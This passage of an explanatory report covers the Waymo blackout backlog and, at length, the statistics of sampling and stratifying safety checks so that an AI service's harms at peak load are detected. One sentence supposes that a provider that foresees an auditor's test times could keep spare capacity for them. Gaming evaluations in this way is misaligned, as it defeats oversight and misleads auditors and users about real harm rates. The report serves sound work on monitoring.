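| 120 | 40 | 0 | None |

This failure barely shows in daily averages. The helpers receive 62,400 requests over the day and could have handled 115,200, so they are busy 54% of the time. A manager who saw only that figure might well cut staff. The average wait also looks tolerable at 2.3 minutes, but 9,600 requests wait 15 minutes on average, while the other 52,800 hardly wait at all.

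The harm also outlasts the surge in requests. Half of the total waiting time happens in the second hour, when requests are arriving at the normal rate.

Hiring more helpers would work, but it is expensive. Sixty helpers could keep up with the surge, but they would be busy only 36% of the day. Cutting the number of requests during the surge by a third would prevent the queue just as well. If neither is possible, the helpers can at least answer the most urgent requests first. If one request in ten is urgent, those requests would hardly wait, while the average wait for the others would rise from 15 minutes to about 17. This is worth doing if the software can tell which requests are urgent.

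### Waymo's account of the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility said the outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected, according to Smart Cities Dive. Many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

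Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars but do not drive them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car that is unsure sends an assistant a specific question and can use or reject the advice it gets. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing and stay where they are until someone answers.

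Waymo published its first explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, three days after the outage. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage had caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. In some cases the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and it said they had been effective in smaller outages. The queue example would predict this, because the checks work as long as requests stay below the helpers' capacity. Success in small outages is therefore weak evidence that the checks will work in a large one.

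Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services. Some traffic signals were dark as early as noon, but the company reported no notable problems with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to run well above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except in areas still without power.

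Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the CPUC's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it could not always tell whether the help had been necessary.

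These figures are easy to misread. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the SFCTA (the county's transportation authority) of a later hearing, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's number is a count of stops, and one car could stop several times. The SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes these as cars stopped in junctions, but according to Waymo's filing, they included cars parked out of the way of traffic.

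### Evidence from city records

Waymo chose which numbers to release. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later the company released only the totals, and San Francisco still has no access to the location and duration of each stop.

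*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's own count of incidents involving driverless cars. Staff combined 311 and 911 calls with reports from the fire department and transit operators, then removed duplicates. They found 42 incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. This timing fits a backlog, although people may also have reported some cars long after they stopped.

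Several incidents delayed emergency services or public transport:

- At 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm met a disabled Waymo car on its way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43 pm about a car that was blocking a street near a working fire. One of them was still on hold ten minutes later.
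- In seven incidents, stationary cars blocked city transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

Waymo's hotline for emergency workers was evidently overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already unusually busy, since the city received about 40% more 911 calls than on an average day. There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

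The city's evidence has limits, most of which the SFMTA acknowledges. Staff did not design the records to measure the effects of driverless cars, and they probably missed many incidents because they had more urgent work to do. The outage also caused delays that are hard to separate from those the cars caused. San Francisco had an interest in the outcome, since it was using the filing to argue for stricter rules. Still, the dispatch and phone call times come from operational logs, and they show that stationary cars delayed emergency crews. The filing does not report what happened to the ambulance's patient, and nobody has shown publicly that the delay led to an injury or death.

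### Whether the backlog explains the stalled cars

The car at the substation is hard to reconcile with Waymo's explanation, because it was blocking traffic more than two and a half hours before the reported surge in requests. Slow confirmations may not fully explain the ambulance case either. City staff asked Waymo when a field team would arrive, which suggests that someone had to collect the car. At least three groups were therefore under pressure that evening (remote assistants, hotline staff and retrieval crews), and a shortage in any of them could have kept a street blocked.

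Seventy assistants could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes if all of them had been available to San Francisco and each request had taken 30 seconds. Blockages of 40 minutes would then require repeated requests, much slower answers, fewer available assistants, or some failure other than the confirmation queue. Waymo has not published the figures needed to tell which of these explains the blockages.

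Another possible cause is a failure of the mobile network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News attributed the stoppages to cars losing contact with their base. But a car with no connection cannot send a request, so a complete network failure would not produce the surge in requests that Waymo recorded. Patchy coverage could have produced it, for instance if cars had to send requests repeatedly or assistants took longer over each one, but this is conjecture.

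In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith also speculated that companies may manage their queues badly, making delays longer than a shortage of helpers alone would. He noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, and clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. Similar feedback could stop the invented queue from shrinking. If each of the 2,400 waiting requests led to one more request per hour, the extra 40 requests a minute would use up all of the helpers' spare capacity.

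Other critics focused less on the exact mechanism than on the lack of preparation. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He also argued that regulators should now demand proof that companies can cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations.

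Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took nearly the opposite view, telling CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that less human interference would make them safer. He could be right about dark traffic lights, since Waymo's cars crossed thousands of them successfully. But removing the confirmation step would also remove any protection it gives when a car is wrong, and Waymo has not published how often its assistants correct a car.

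### Changes by Waymo and the regulators

Waymo responded mainly by trying to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and by late January it had a system for marking a blackout area. It also introduced internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can act sooner. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to the SFCTA, the company would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

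These measures match the remedies in the queue example, apart from hiring more helpers. But no outside body appears to have tested them in an outage of similar size. San Francisco had another serious traffic jam involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see fireworks. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) lists the volume of cars among several causes, and the specific complaints against Waymo in the article come from a competitor. There is no public evidence that a queue for remote help caused the jam, so we can learn little from it about whether the December fixes work.

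California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the DMV's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report more data on cars that become immobilised. The emergency provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The 30-second limit directly addresses the hotline queue. The summary mentions training and licensing standards for remote staff, but no minimum staffing level and no time limit for answering the cars' own requests.

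San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, considers the state's rules inadequate. In a July letter covered in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he cited the blackout and the July jam and asked for proof that driverless systems can handle large incidents. The CPUC has moved slowly. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers matters such as permits and airports but has no section on the outage, and the commission could not vote on it before 8 October. As of early October 2026, neither state agency appears to have published a finding on what caused the December stoppages.

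Outsiders cannot easily work out how close other fleets are to the same failure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven driverless-car companies he asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Without the normal rate of requests, even someone who knows the number of remote staff cannot calculate how large a surge they could handle.

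### Surges in alerts and patients in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem with software that alerts staff to patients who may be deteriorating. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When the pandemic began in 2020, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The likely reason is again a common cause, since COVID-19 produces many of the signs that such models use to predict sepsis. The study measured only the number of alerts, so it did not establish whether nurses responded more slowly or whether any patient was worse off.

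Evidence of harm comes from research on crowded emergency departments, which did not involve AI. In *Effect of Emergency Department Crowding on Outcomes of Admitted Patients*, Sun, Hsia and colleagues (2013) analysed 995,379 emergency admissions to 187 Californian hospitals in 2007. They measured crowding by how many hours a hospital turned ambulances away, and compared each hospital's most crowded quarter of days with its other days. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, patients admitted on the crowded days had 5% higher odds of dying in hospital (95% confidence interval 2% to 8%). The researchers estimated that crowding accounted for about 300 extra deaths that year. Because the study was observational, some of the difference could reflect sicker patients arriving on busy days.

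## Why fixed schedules miss harms that occur only at peaks

The Californian hospital study could detect a 5% rise in the odds of dying because it had a record of every admission, on both crowded and quiet days. If an AI operator checks only a sample of responses on a fixed schedule, the number of checks made during peaks depends on chance, or on a timetable that may never include a peak.

The invented service illustrates roughly how often fixed schedules miss such harms. Its harm is again confined to six peak hours on three days, when 0.5% of responses are harmful. Suppose its operator can run 3,000 checks a month, using either test prompts or reviews of real responses. For simplicity, assume that a check always detects a harmful answer, and that test prompts get harmful answers as often as real requests do at the same load.

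### Checks at the wrong time

Sending 100 test prompts at 3 am every day uses up the month's 3,000 checks. If the peaks all come in the daytime, none of the prompts coincides with one, and the operator never finds the harms that occur only at peaks. Sending ten times as many prompts at 3 am wouldn't change that.

Moving the check to a randomly chosen hour each day helps a little. The six peak hours make up only 0.83% of the month. On a day with a peak, 22 of the 24 hours are outside it, so the chance of missing all three peaks is

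$$\left(\frac{22}{24}\right)^3 \approx 0.77.$$

Even when a check falls in a peak hour, the chance that its 100 prompts produce at least one harmful answer is only $1-0.995^{100}$, or 39%. Combined with the chance that a check falls in a peak hour at all, this means the operator would detect the harm in about 9.5% of months. The operator would wait ten and a half months on average to detect its first case, and by then the service would have given users roughly 12,000 harmful responses.

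The operator could instead spread its 3,000 prompts over the whole month, at about four an hour. Every peak would then get some prompts, but only 25 would fall in peaks altogether, and the chance of finding a harmful answer would be 12%. So the random daily check does badly mainly because peaks take up so little time. Bunching the prompts into 30 hours makes it only slightly worse.

### Peaks diluted in a monthly sample

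Drawing the 3,000 checks at random from the month's real responses does better, because busy hours contribute more responses to the sample. Peaks account for 3.25% of requests, so the sample contains about 98 peak responses, of which an average of 0.49 are harmful. The sample still contains no harmful response 61% of the time.

A clean sample does set a limit on how common the harm can be. If the harm rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent responses are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

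$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sample of 3,000 responses contains no harmful ones, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of harmful responses. The true rate over the month is 0.016%, so an operator that announced "fewer than one response in a thousand is harmful" would be right about the month. During the peaks, however, the true rate is 0.5%, five times the bound.

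A monthly bound does not apply to the peaks alone. If reviewers record the load for each response, they can apply the rule to just the 98 peak responses and get a bound of 3.1%. The monthly bound of 0.1% leads to the same figure, because it allows 7,380 harmful responses, which would be 3.1% of peak requests if all of them occurred at peaks. The clean sample therefore cannot rule out a peak rate six times the real one.

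The rule also assumes that the checks are independent, but prompts sent in the same hour share that hour's load. For questions about load, the random daily check therefore supplies 30 observations rather than 3,000. Finding no harm in those 30 hours is compatible with harm in up to about 10% of hours, or 72 hours a month. The service has only six peak hours, so the checks can't rule out harm in all of them.

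Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the strength of a clean result by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Suppose the operator thinks the service is equally likely to have the peak-only harm described above or no harm at all. A random sample of 3,000 responses has a 61% chance of being clean if the harm exists and a 100% chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.61, so a clean sample should lower the operator's probability for the harm from 50% to 38%. If the operator instead samples 598 responses from the peaks and all are clean, the probability should fall from 50% to about 5%.

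Clean results become weaker evidence as a harm becomes rarer. Kaur calculates that at a harm rate of 1%, 299 clean results are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing a system below 5%. At the invented service's monthly rate, the same standard requires about 18,400. The paper is a preprint from a security company's research lab, but this calculation is easy to check. It assumes that test inputs represent the inputs a system gets in use. A check at 3 am could meet that condition by using an exact copy of the day's prompts and still give the wrong answer, because the servers and safeguards would be under less strain.

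Dilution can also hide a harm when an automated judge labels every response. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in a thousand would flag 0.1% of responses in a month without any harm. In the invented month it would flag 0.116%, a difference that a manager comparing monthly totals could easily dismiss. It would flag 0.23% on the three days with peaks and 0.6% in the peak hours themselves. Reporting the same flags by the hour would therefore show a sixfold rise instead of an increase of about a sixth, with almost no extra work.

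### Timetables that share a rhythm with load

Systematic sampling takes every $k$th item from an ordered list, usually after a random start. It is convenient, and for many lists it works about as well as a random draw. It can fail badly when the list has a cycle and $k$ is a multiple of the cycle's length. Roughan's *A Comparison of Poisson and Uniform Sampling for Active Measurements* gives the simplest example, a cosine wave that varies between −1 and 1 around an average of 0. If it is measured once per cycle, always at the peak, its average appears to be 1, and more such measurements do not improve the estimate.

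Suppose the invented service's three peaks all run from noon to 2 pm. The operator picks one hour of the day at random and checks at that hour every day for the month. Of the 24 possible timetables, 22 miss all three peaks and two include a check during each of them. A timetable covers 0.25 peak hours on average, the same as when the operator picks a new hour at random each day, so neither method is biased. But the chance of missing every peak is 92% with a fixed hour, compared with 77% with a new hour each day. An operator that keeps the same hour for years will leave the other 23 hours unchecked for all that time.

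Checking every 25 hours instead of every 24 would ensure that no hour of the day is always missed, since each check would come an hour later in the day than the last. If the first check is at a random time and peaks never occur on consecutive days, a check would fall in a peak in 24% of months, about the same as with random timing.

*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) warns that network measurements at fixed intervals may capture only part of a periodic pattern. It adds that people can anticipate such measurements and manipulate the results. An AI provider that knew when an auditor's tests would arrive could, for example, keep spare capacity free for them. Measurement traffic can also disturb the network it measures. A hundred prompts are only 1% of a normal hour's traffic on the invented service, but a large test suite could add noticeably to a peak.

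*GardenBench*, the daily benchmark, starts its runs at 2 am Eastern time. Its designers credit the constant hour with making the results reliable, but testing at the same hour also prevents the benchmark from detecting differences between times of day. 2 am in New York is morning in Berlin and afternoon in Beijing, so the runs may fall at a busy hour for a provider with many Asian customers.

How much this matters for AI systems depends on whether their quality varies in a regular cycle, and the evidence is mixed. Tschisgale and Wulff cite earlier research in which use of conversational AI peaked during working hours on weekdays, so a cycle in demand is fairly well supported. Their evidence for a matching cycle in the quality of GPT-4o's answers is weak, for the reasons given earlier. *Agents of Discovery* (2025), which ran the same task with GPT-4.1 over five days, found faster responses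 at the weekend, presumably because of lower load. Average results stayed fairly stable, but that comparison included only successful runs. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, which the researchers regarded as normal variation. Five days are too few to show whether failures rise with load.

Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spacing checks evenly over at least a full week, ideally one an hour, with several repetitions each time. This is good advice for estimating average quality when there is a regular cycle, but it is less useful for rare peaks. On the invented service, their own timetable of ten queries every three hours would have a two-in-three chance of catching a given two-hour peak. Even if it caught the peak, there would be only a 5% chance that any of the ten answers was harmful. Three irregular peaks a month would also barely register in an analysis that looks for repeating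 cycles. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge that three-hour gaps increase the risk of aliasing, in which a fast cycle looks like a slower one because the measurements are too far apart.

### Random times and random requests

Paxson recommends Poisson sampling, which draws random gaps between measurements from an exponential distribution. Nobody can predict the next check from the earlier ones, and the timing cannot synchronize with a cycle. An operator can get much the same effect by running a chosen number of checks at random times during the month. With 30 such checks, the chance of missing every peak hour on the hypothetical service is 78%, almost the same as with one random hour a day.

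The mathematical support comes from *Poisson Arrivals See Time Averages* (Wolff, 1982), whose result is usually shortened to PASTA. If customers arrive at a queue in a Poisson process with a constant rate, the long-run fraction who find the queue in a given state equals the fraction of time it spends in that state. For example, if a queue is full 10% of the time, 10% of arrivals will find it full. The main condition, called "lack of anticipation", is that future arrivals must be independent of the system's past. Checks at random times chosen in advance satisfy this condition, but real requests may not, for instance if users resend their question after a slow answer.

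Traffic on an AI service also rises and falls, and Wolff extends the result to that case. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the arrival rate at time $t$, and let $U(t)$ be 1 during a peak and 0 otherwise. Over a period of length $T$, the share of arrivals that find the system in a peak tends towards

$$\frac{\int_0^T U(t)\,\lambda(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt}.$$

If $\lambda$ is constant, it cancels, and the formula gives the share of time spent in peaks. On the invented service, $\lambda$ is four times as high in peaks, so the formula gives 240,000 / 7,380,000, or 3.25%, while peaks take up 0.83% of the time.

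Checks at random times therefore estimate the harm rate averaged over time, whereas a random sample of requests estimates the rate users experience. If the sample is drawn from a complete log, this holds even when users resend their questions, which breaks Wolff's condition. On average, one test prompt in 24,000 sent at random times gets a harmful answer, compared with one user request in 6,150. An operator that reported the first figure as its harm rate would understate the risk to users by a factor of nearly four.

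Reading a fixed number of real responses every hour causes the same error, because each peak response has a quarter of the usual chance of selection. The operator can correct the estimate by weighting each hour by its traffic, which the ordinary counts already record. Weighting adds no peak responses to the sample, so it doesn't improve the chance of finding a harm.

PASTA also describes only long-run averages. Over many years, random daily checks would put the right share of prompts in peaks, but in 77% of months they would put none there. Roughan, writing about network measurements, similarly notes that the theorem does not specify how quickly a sample average approaches the true one.

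### The case for fixed schedules

A fixed schedule is easier to staff and budget for, and it needs no live measurement of load or decision about what counts as a peak. It is also easier to analyse, which is why Raisanen, Grotefeld and Morton (2002), in *Network performance measurement with periodic streams*, defend regular intervals even for network faults that are rare but important. They wanted independent teams to get comparable results, and their standard requires a random start time for each series of measurements to reduce the risk of synchrony. But their case for catching short faults depends on sampling far more often than once a day, with typical streams of 10 to 100 packets a second.

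Checking at the same hour also keeps conditions similar from day to day, which makes drift easier to detect. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, *GardenBench* recorded a possible decline in GPT-5.6 Sol within days, and OpenAI reported changes to the model on 29 July. If the runs had taken place at random hours, a difference between busy and quiet times could have looked like a change in the model, or hidden a real one.

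Operators that mainly want an unbiased average can keep a constant rate and make the timing random, with little loss of precision. Roughan finds that, for unrelated measurements over a fixed period, random timing increases the variance of an average by up to 32% with very few measurements, but by only about 2% with 50. When measurements are related, either random or regular timing can be more accurate. The load on the network affected accuracy far more than the choice of timing. Roughan also discusses an earlier experimental study that found little practical difference between the two methods, but he points out that such experiments cannot prove that synchrony never occurs.

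A constant sampling rate also helps when nobody knows when the harm occurs. The chance that a random sample of requests contains a harmful response depends only on how many there are in the month. Suppose a faulty overnight update, rather than load, causes the 1,200 harmful responses during six quiet hours, when 2% of responses are harmful. A random sample of 3,000 would again find at least one 39% of the time. A team that had moved all of its checks to the peaks would find none. The same could happen if the team measured load badly, for example by watching total traffic while one group of servers was overloaded. It is therefore worth keeping some checks at a constant rate even after a team suspects that the harm occurs at peaks.

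### What a higher rate costs

Raising the rate can solve the dilution problem. If peaks hold a share $f$ of requests and the harm rate in them is $p$, a random sample has a 95% chance of containing a harmful response when its size is about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{f p}.$$

For the invented service, that is about 18,400 responses, or 0.25% of the month's traffic. Reading them at two minutes each would take 613 hours, the work of almost four full-time reviewers. If 5% of peak responses were harmful, 1,840 reviews would be enough. They would take 61 hours, which most operators could manage. If only 0.05% were harmful, the operator would need 184,000 reviews and more than 6,100 hours. Reviewing a larger share of responses is therefore reasonable when harms are fairly common during peaks or when peaks account for much of the traffic.

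Test prompts with known answers take less work to check because software can score them. Sending 100 every hour would put 600 in the peaks and find the harm in 95% of months. The table compares this schedule with the others.

| Schedule | Checks per month | Average number in peaks | Chance of finding the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts at 3 am daily | 3,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 prompts at a random hour daily | 3,000 | 25 | 9.5% |
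| About four prompts every hour | 3,000 | 25 | 12% |
| Random sample of requests | 3,000 | 98 | 39% |
| 100 prompts every hour | 72,000 | 600 | 95% |
| Larger random sample of requests | 18,400 | 598 | 95% |

A complete run of *GardenBench* costs about $50, so 30 days of testing would cost about $1,500 with daily runs and $36,000 with hourly runs. Each run takes up to an hour, so hourly tests would run almost all the time. The budget already limits testing, as the benchmark tests some of the more expensive models less than once a day.

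The reading time becomes much harder to justify when the operator wants to estimate the rate of harm at peaks as well as detect it. A margin of error of 0.1 percentage points requires 19,000 peak responses. A random sample of the whole month would need about 590,000 responses to include that many, and reading them would take nearly 20,000 hours. About 97% of that time would be spent on responses from normal hours. The operator could avoid most of this extra reading by sampling peak requests at a higher rate.

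## Stratified sampling by load

Stratified sampling lets an operator read more peak responses without reading more of everything else. The operator divides requests into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here the strata are load levels. The invented service has two, with 240,000 requests a month in peaks and 7,140,000 in normal hours.

Suppose the operator splits its 3,000 monthly reviews evenly between peak and off-peak traffic. The 1,500 peak reviews then include 7.5 harmful responses on average, and the chance that they include none is $0.995^{1500}$, or about 0.05%. A uniform sample of 3,000 would take the same 100 hours to read but would miss the harm 61% of the time.

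### Weighting the results

Half of this sample comes from 3.25% of the traffic, so its raw average is misleading. An operator that divided 7.5 harmful responses by 3,000 reviews would report a harm rate of 0.25%, about 15 times the true rate for the month.

The remedy is to count each reviewed response as many times as the number of requests it stands for. That number follows from the inclusion probability, the chance that a given request enters the sample. In peaks it is 1,500 / 240,000, or 1 in 160, so each reviewed response stands for 160 requests. In normal hours it is 1 in 4,760. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952, adds up these weights for the harmful responses in the sample $S$:

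$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is harmful and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is its inclusion probability. If reviewers find eight harmful responses in peaks and none in normal hours, the estimate is 8 × 160 = 1,280 harmful responses, compared with a true count of 1,200. Dividing the estimate by the month's 7,380,000 responses gives a rate of 0.017%.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. A harmful response enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $1/\pi_i$ when it does, so it adds 1 on average. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any division into strata and any split of the reviews, as long as every stratum gets at least one. A poor choice of strata makes the estimate less precise but not biased. The operator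 needs to know each $\pi_i$, and the simplest way is to store it with the response when it is sampled, in case the rates change mid-month.

The even split gives a 95% margin of error of about 860 on the 1,200 harmful responses, and a uniform sample would need around 46,000 reviews to match that precision. However, the even split gives weaker evidence about normal hours. If all 1,500 normal-hour reviews are harmless, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the harm rate in those hours, or about 14,000 harmful responses. The uniform sample's 2,902 normal-hour reviews would have halved that bound.

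### Neyman allocation

An even split is easy to explain, but nothing makes it the best one. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described the split that gives the most precise estimate of an overall total. Let stratum $h$ contain $N_h$ requests, of which reviewers read $n_h$, and let $S_h$ be the standard deviation of the outcome within it. When reviewers read only a small fraction of each stratum, the variance of the estimated total is about

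$$\sum_h \frac{N_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

One extra review in stratum $h$ lowers this by roughly $N_h^2 S_h^2 / n_h^2$. If that saving is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a review there improves the estimate. At the best split the savings must therefore be equal, which means that $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h S_h$. With $n$ reviews in total,

$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}.$$

For an outcome that is either harmful or harmless, $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, where $p_h$ is the harm rate. Planners therefore need to assume the very rates they want to measure. Say they assume 0.5% in peaks and 1 in 100,000 in normal hours. Then $N_h S_h$ is about 16,900 for peaks and 22,600 for normal hours, so peaks get 43% of the reviews. The split is quite sensitive to the second assumption:

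| Assumed harm rate in normal hours | Reviews in peaks | Chance of missing the peak harm | Weight of one normal-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 575 | 5.6% | 2,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,285 | 0.16% | 4,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,110 | 0.003% | 8,000 |
| Zero | 3,000 | Under 0.0001% | None reviewed |

Large weights make the estimated monthly total erratic. If the rate in normal hours is 1 in 100,000, those hours produce 71 harmful responses a month, and the 1,715 normal-hour reviews include one of them in only 1.7% of months. In the other months, the estimate misses all 71. When reviewers find one, it adds about 4,200 to the estimated total and more than quadruples it. An operator in that position would do better to report the two strata separately and read more normal-hour responses before announcing results.

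Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the variance in each stratum would take many labels. They instead divide reviews in proportion to traffic. That is reasonable for many purposes, but on the invented service it would give peaks 98 reviews, the same as a uniform sample gives them on average, and would lower the variance by only 0.5%. Proportional allocation was also the weaker method in Liu and colleagues' tests on a set of exam-style questions, where it reduced mean squared error by 9% compared with uniform sampling. A version of Neyman allocation based on a smaller model's answers reduced it by 16%, close to the 17% possible with the true variances.

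### Assumed zeros and minimum rates

The zero row in the table is the dangerous one, and a team could easily arrive at it by accident if it sets this month's split from last month's results. If the normal-hour rate is 1 in 100,000, there is a 98.5% chance that last month's 1,500 normal-hour reviews were all harmless. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula assigns no reviews to normal hours. The team would not find the mistake in later months because it would no longer be reading normal-hour responses. The estimator also loses its guarantee, which requires every request to have some chance of selection.

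Economists have studied a similar problem in experiments that use a small pilot to decide how many people get a treatment. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, points out that if all the pilot results in one group happen to be identical, the plug-in version of Neyman's formula assigns no one to that group in the main experiment. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that the formula can also do worse than an even split in less extreme cases. In their simplest model, with a pilot of 20 people, it does worse unless one group's standard deviation is at least 1.43 times the other's. High kurtosis, which means that a few extreme values account for much of the variation, makes the problem worse. Applying this to monitoring is an analogy, but rare harms are probably a hard case, since a yes/no outcome at a rate of 0.5% has a kurtosis of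 about 198, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

Yamin addresses this by computing a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and putting the midpoints into Neyman's formula. When the intervals are wide, the split stays close to what a planner with no data would choose. If reviewers of the invented service found eight harmful responses in 1,500 peak reviews and none in 1,500 normal-hour reviews, a rough version of this method would assign only about a tenth of the next 3,000 reviews to peaks. That split is sensible for estimating the monthly total, because 97% of the traffic is in normal hours and an undetected harm there could outweigh all the harm in the peaks. It is a poor split for detecting the peak-only harm, because it leaves a 22% chance of missing it.

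So the right allocation depends on whether the operator wants to estimate an overall rate or find failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts through a small open model, first 5 times each and then 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response doubled from 771 to 1,554. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared ways of choosing test cases for 17 models that classify computer code. Measures of the model's uncertainty were effective at finding failures early, whereas measures based on its internal representations gave more robust estimates of accuracy.

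Setting a minimum number of reviews for each stratum protects against a bad assumption. Liu and colleagues require at least one label per stratum and add an offset of 0.75 to every standard deviation. The offset worked well on their benchmarks, where wrong answers are common. On the invented service, it would be far larger than the real standard deviations, which are 0.07 and below, and would make the split almost proportional again. Requiring a single review doesn't help much either, because one normal-hour response would then carry a weight of 7.14 million.

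It makes more sense to base the minimum on the harm rate that a clean result should rule out. A clean result from 1,000 normal-hour reviews puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the harm rate in those hours. With 600 peak reviews, the operator has a 95% chance of detecting the peak harm. That leaves 1,400 of the 3,000 reviews to allocate by Neyman's formula or by judgement.

### Choosing the load boundaries

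So far the boundary between peak and normal load has exactly matched the point where the harm begins. An operator won't know that point in advance, and setting the boundary too high has different consequences from setting it too low.

If the boundary is too low, ordinary hours dilute the peak stratum. Suppose the operator labels the busiest 60 hours of the month as peak, but the harm occurs in only six of them. The stratum then has 780,000 requests and a harm rate of 0.15%, and the chance that 1,500 reviews miss the harm rises from 0.05% to about 10%.

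Setting the peak-load boundary too high hardly affects detection, but it distorts the estimated total of harmful responses. If only three of the six harmful hours count as peak, the peak sample still includes 7.5 harmful responses on average. The other 600 harmful responses are among 7,260,000 requests labelled normal. In 88% of months the 1,500 normal-hour reviews include none of them, so the operator's estimate is about half the true figure. A team still looking for a harm should therefore worry more about setting the boundary too low, but once it is measuring a known harm, the greater concern is setting it too high.

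Extra strata can reduce both errors. An operator might separate normal, busy and peak hours, and add a fourth stratum for the backlog after each peak. But each stratum needs enough reviews to be informative. Liu and colleagues tried two to eight strata and got the best average results with five, but the differences were modest, and how they drew the boundaries mattered even less. Their strata grouped questions by how much a smaller model's answers varied in meaning, so the best number for load could differ.

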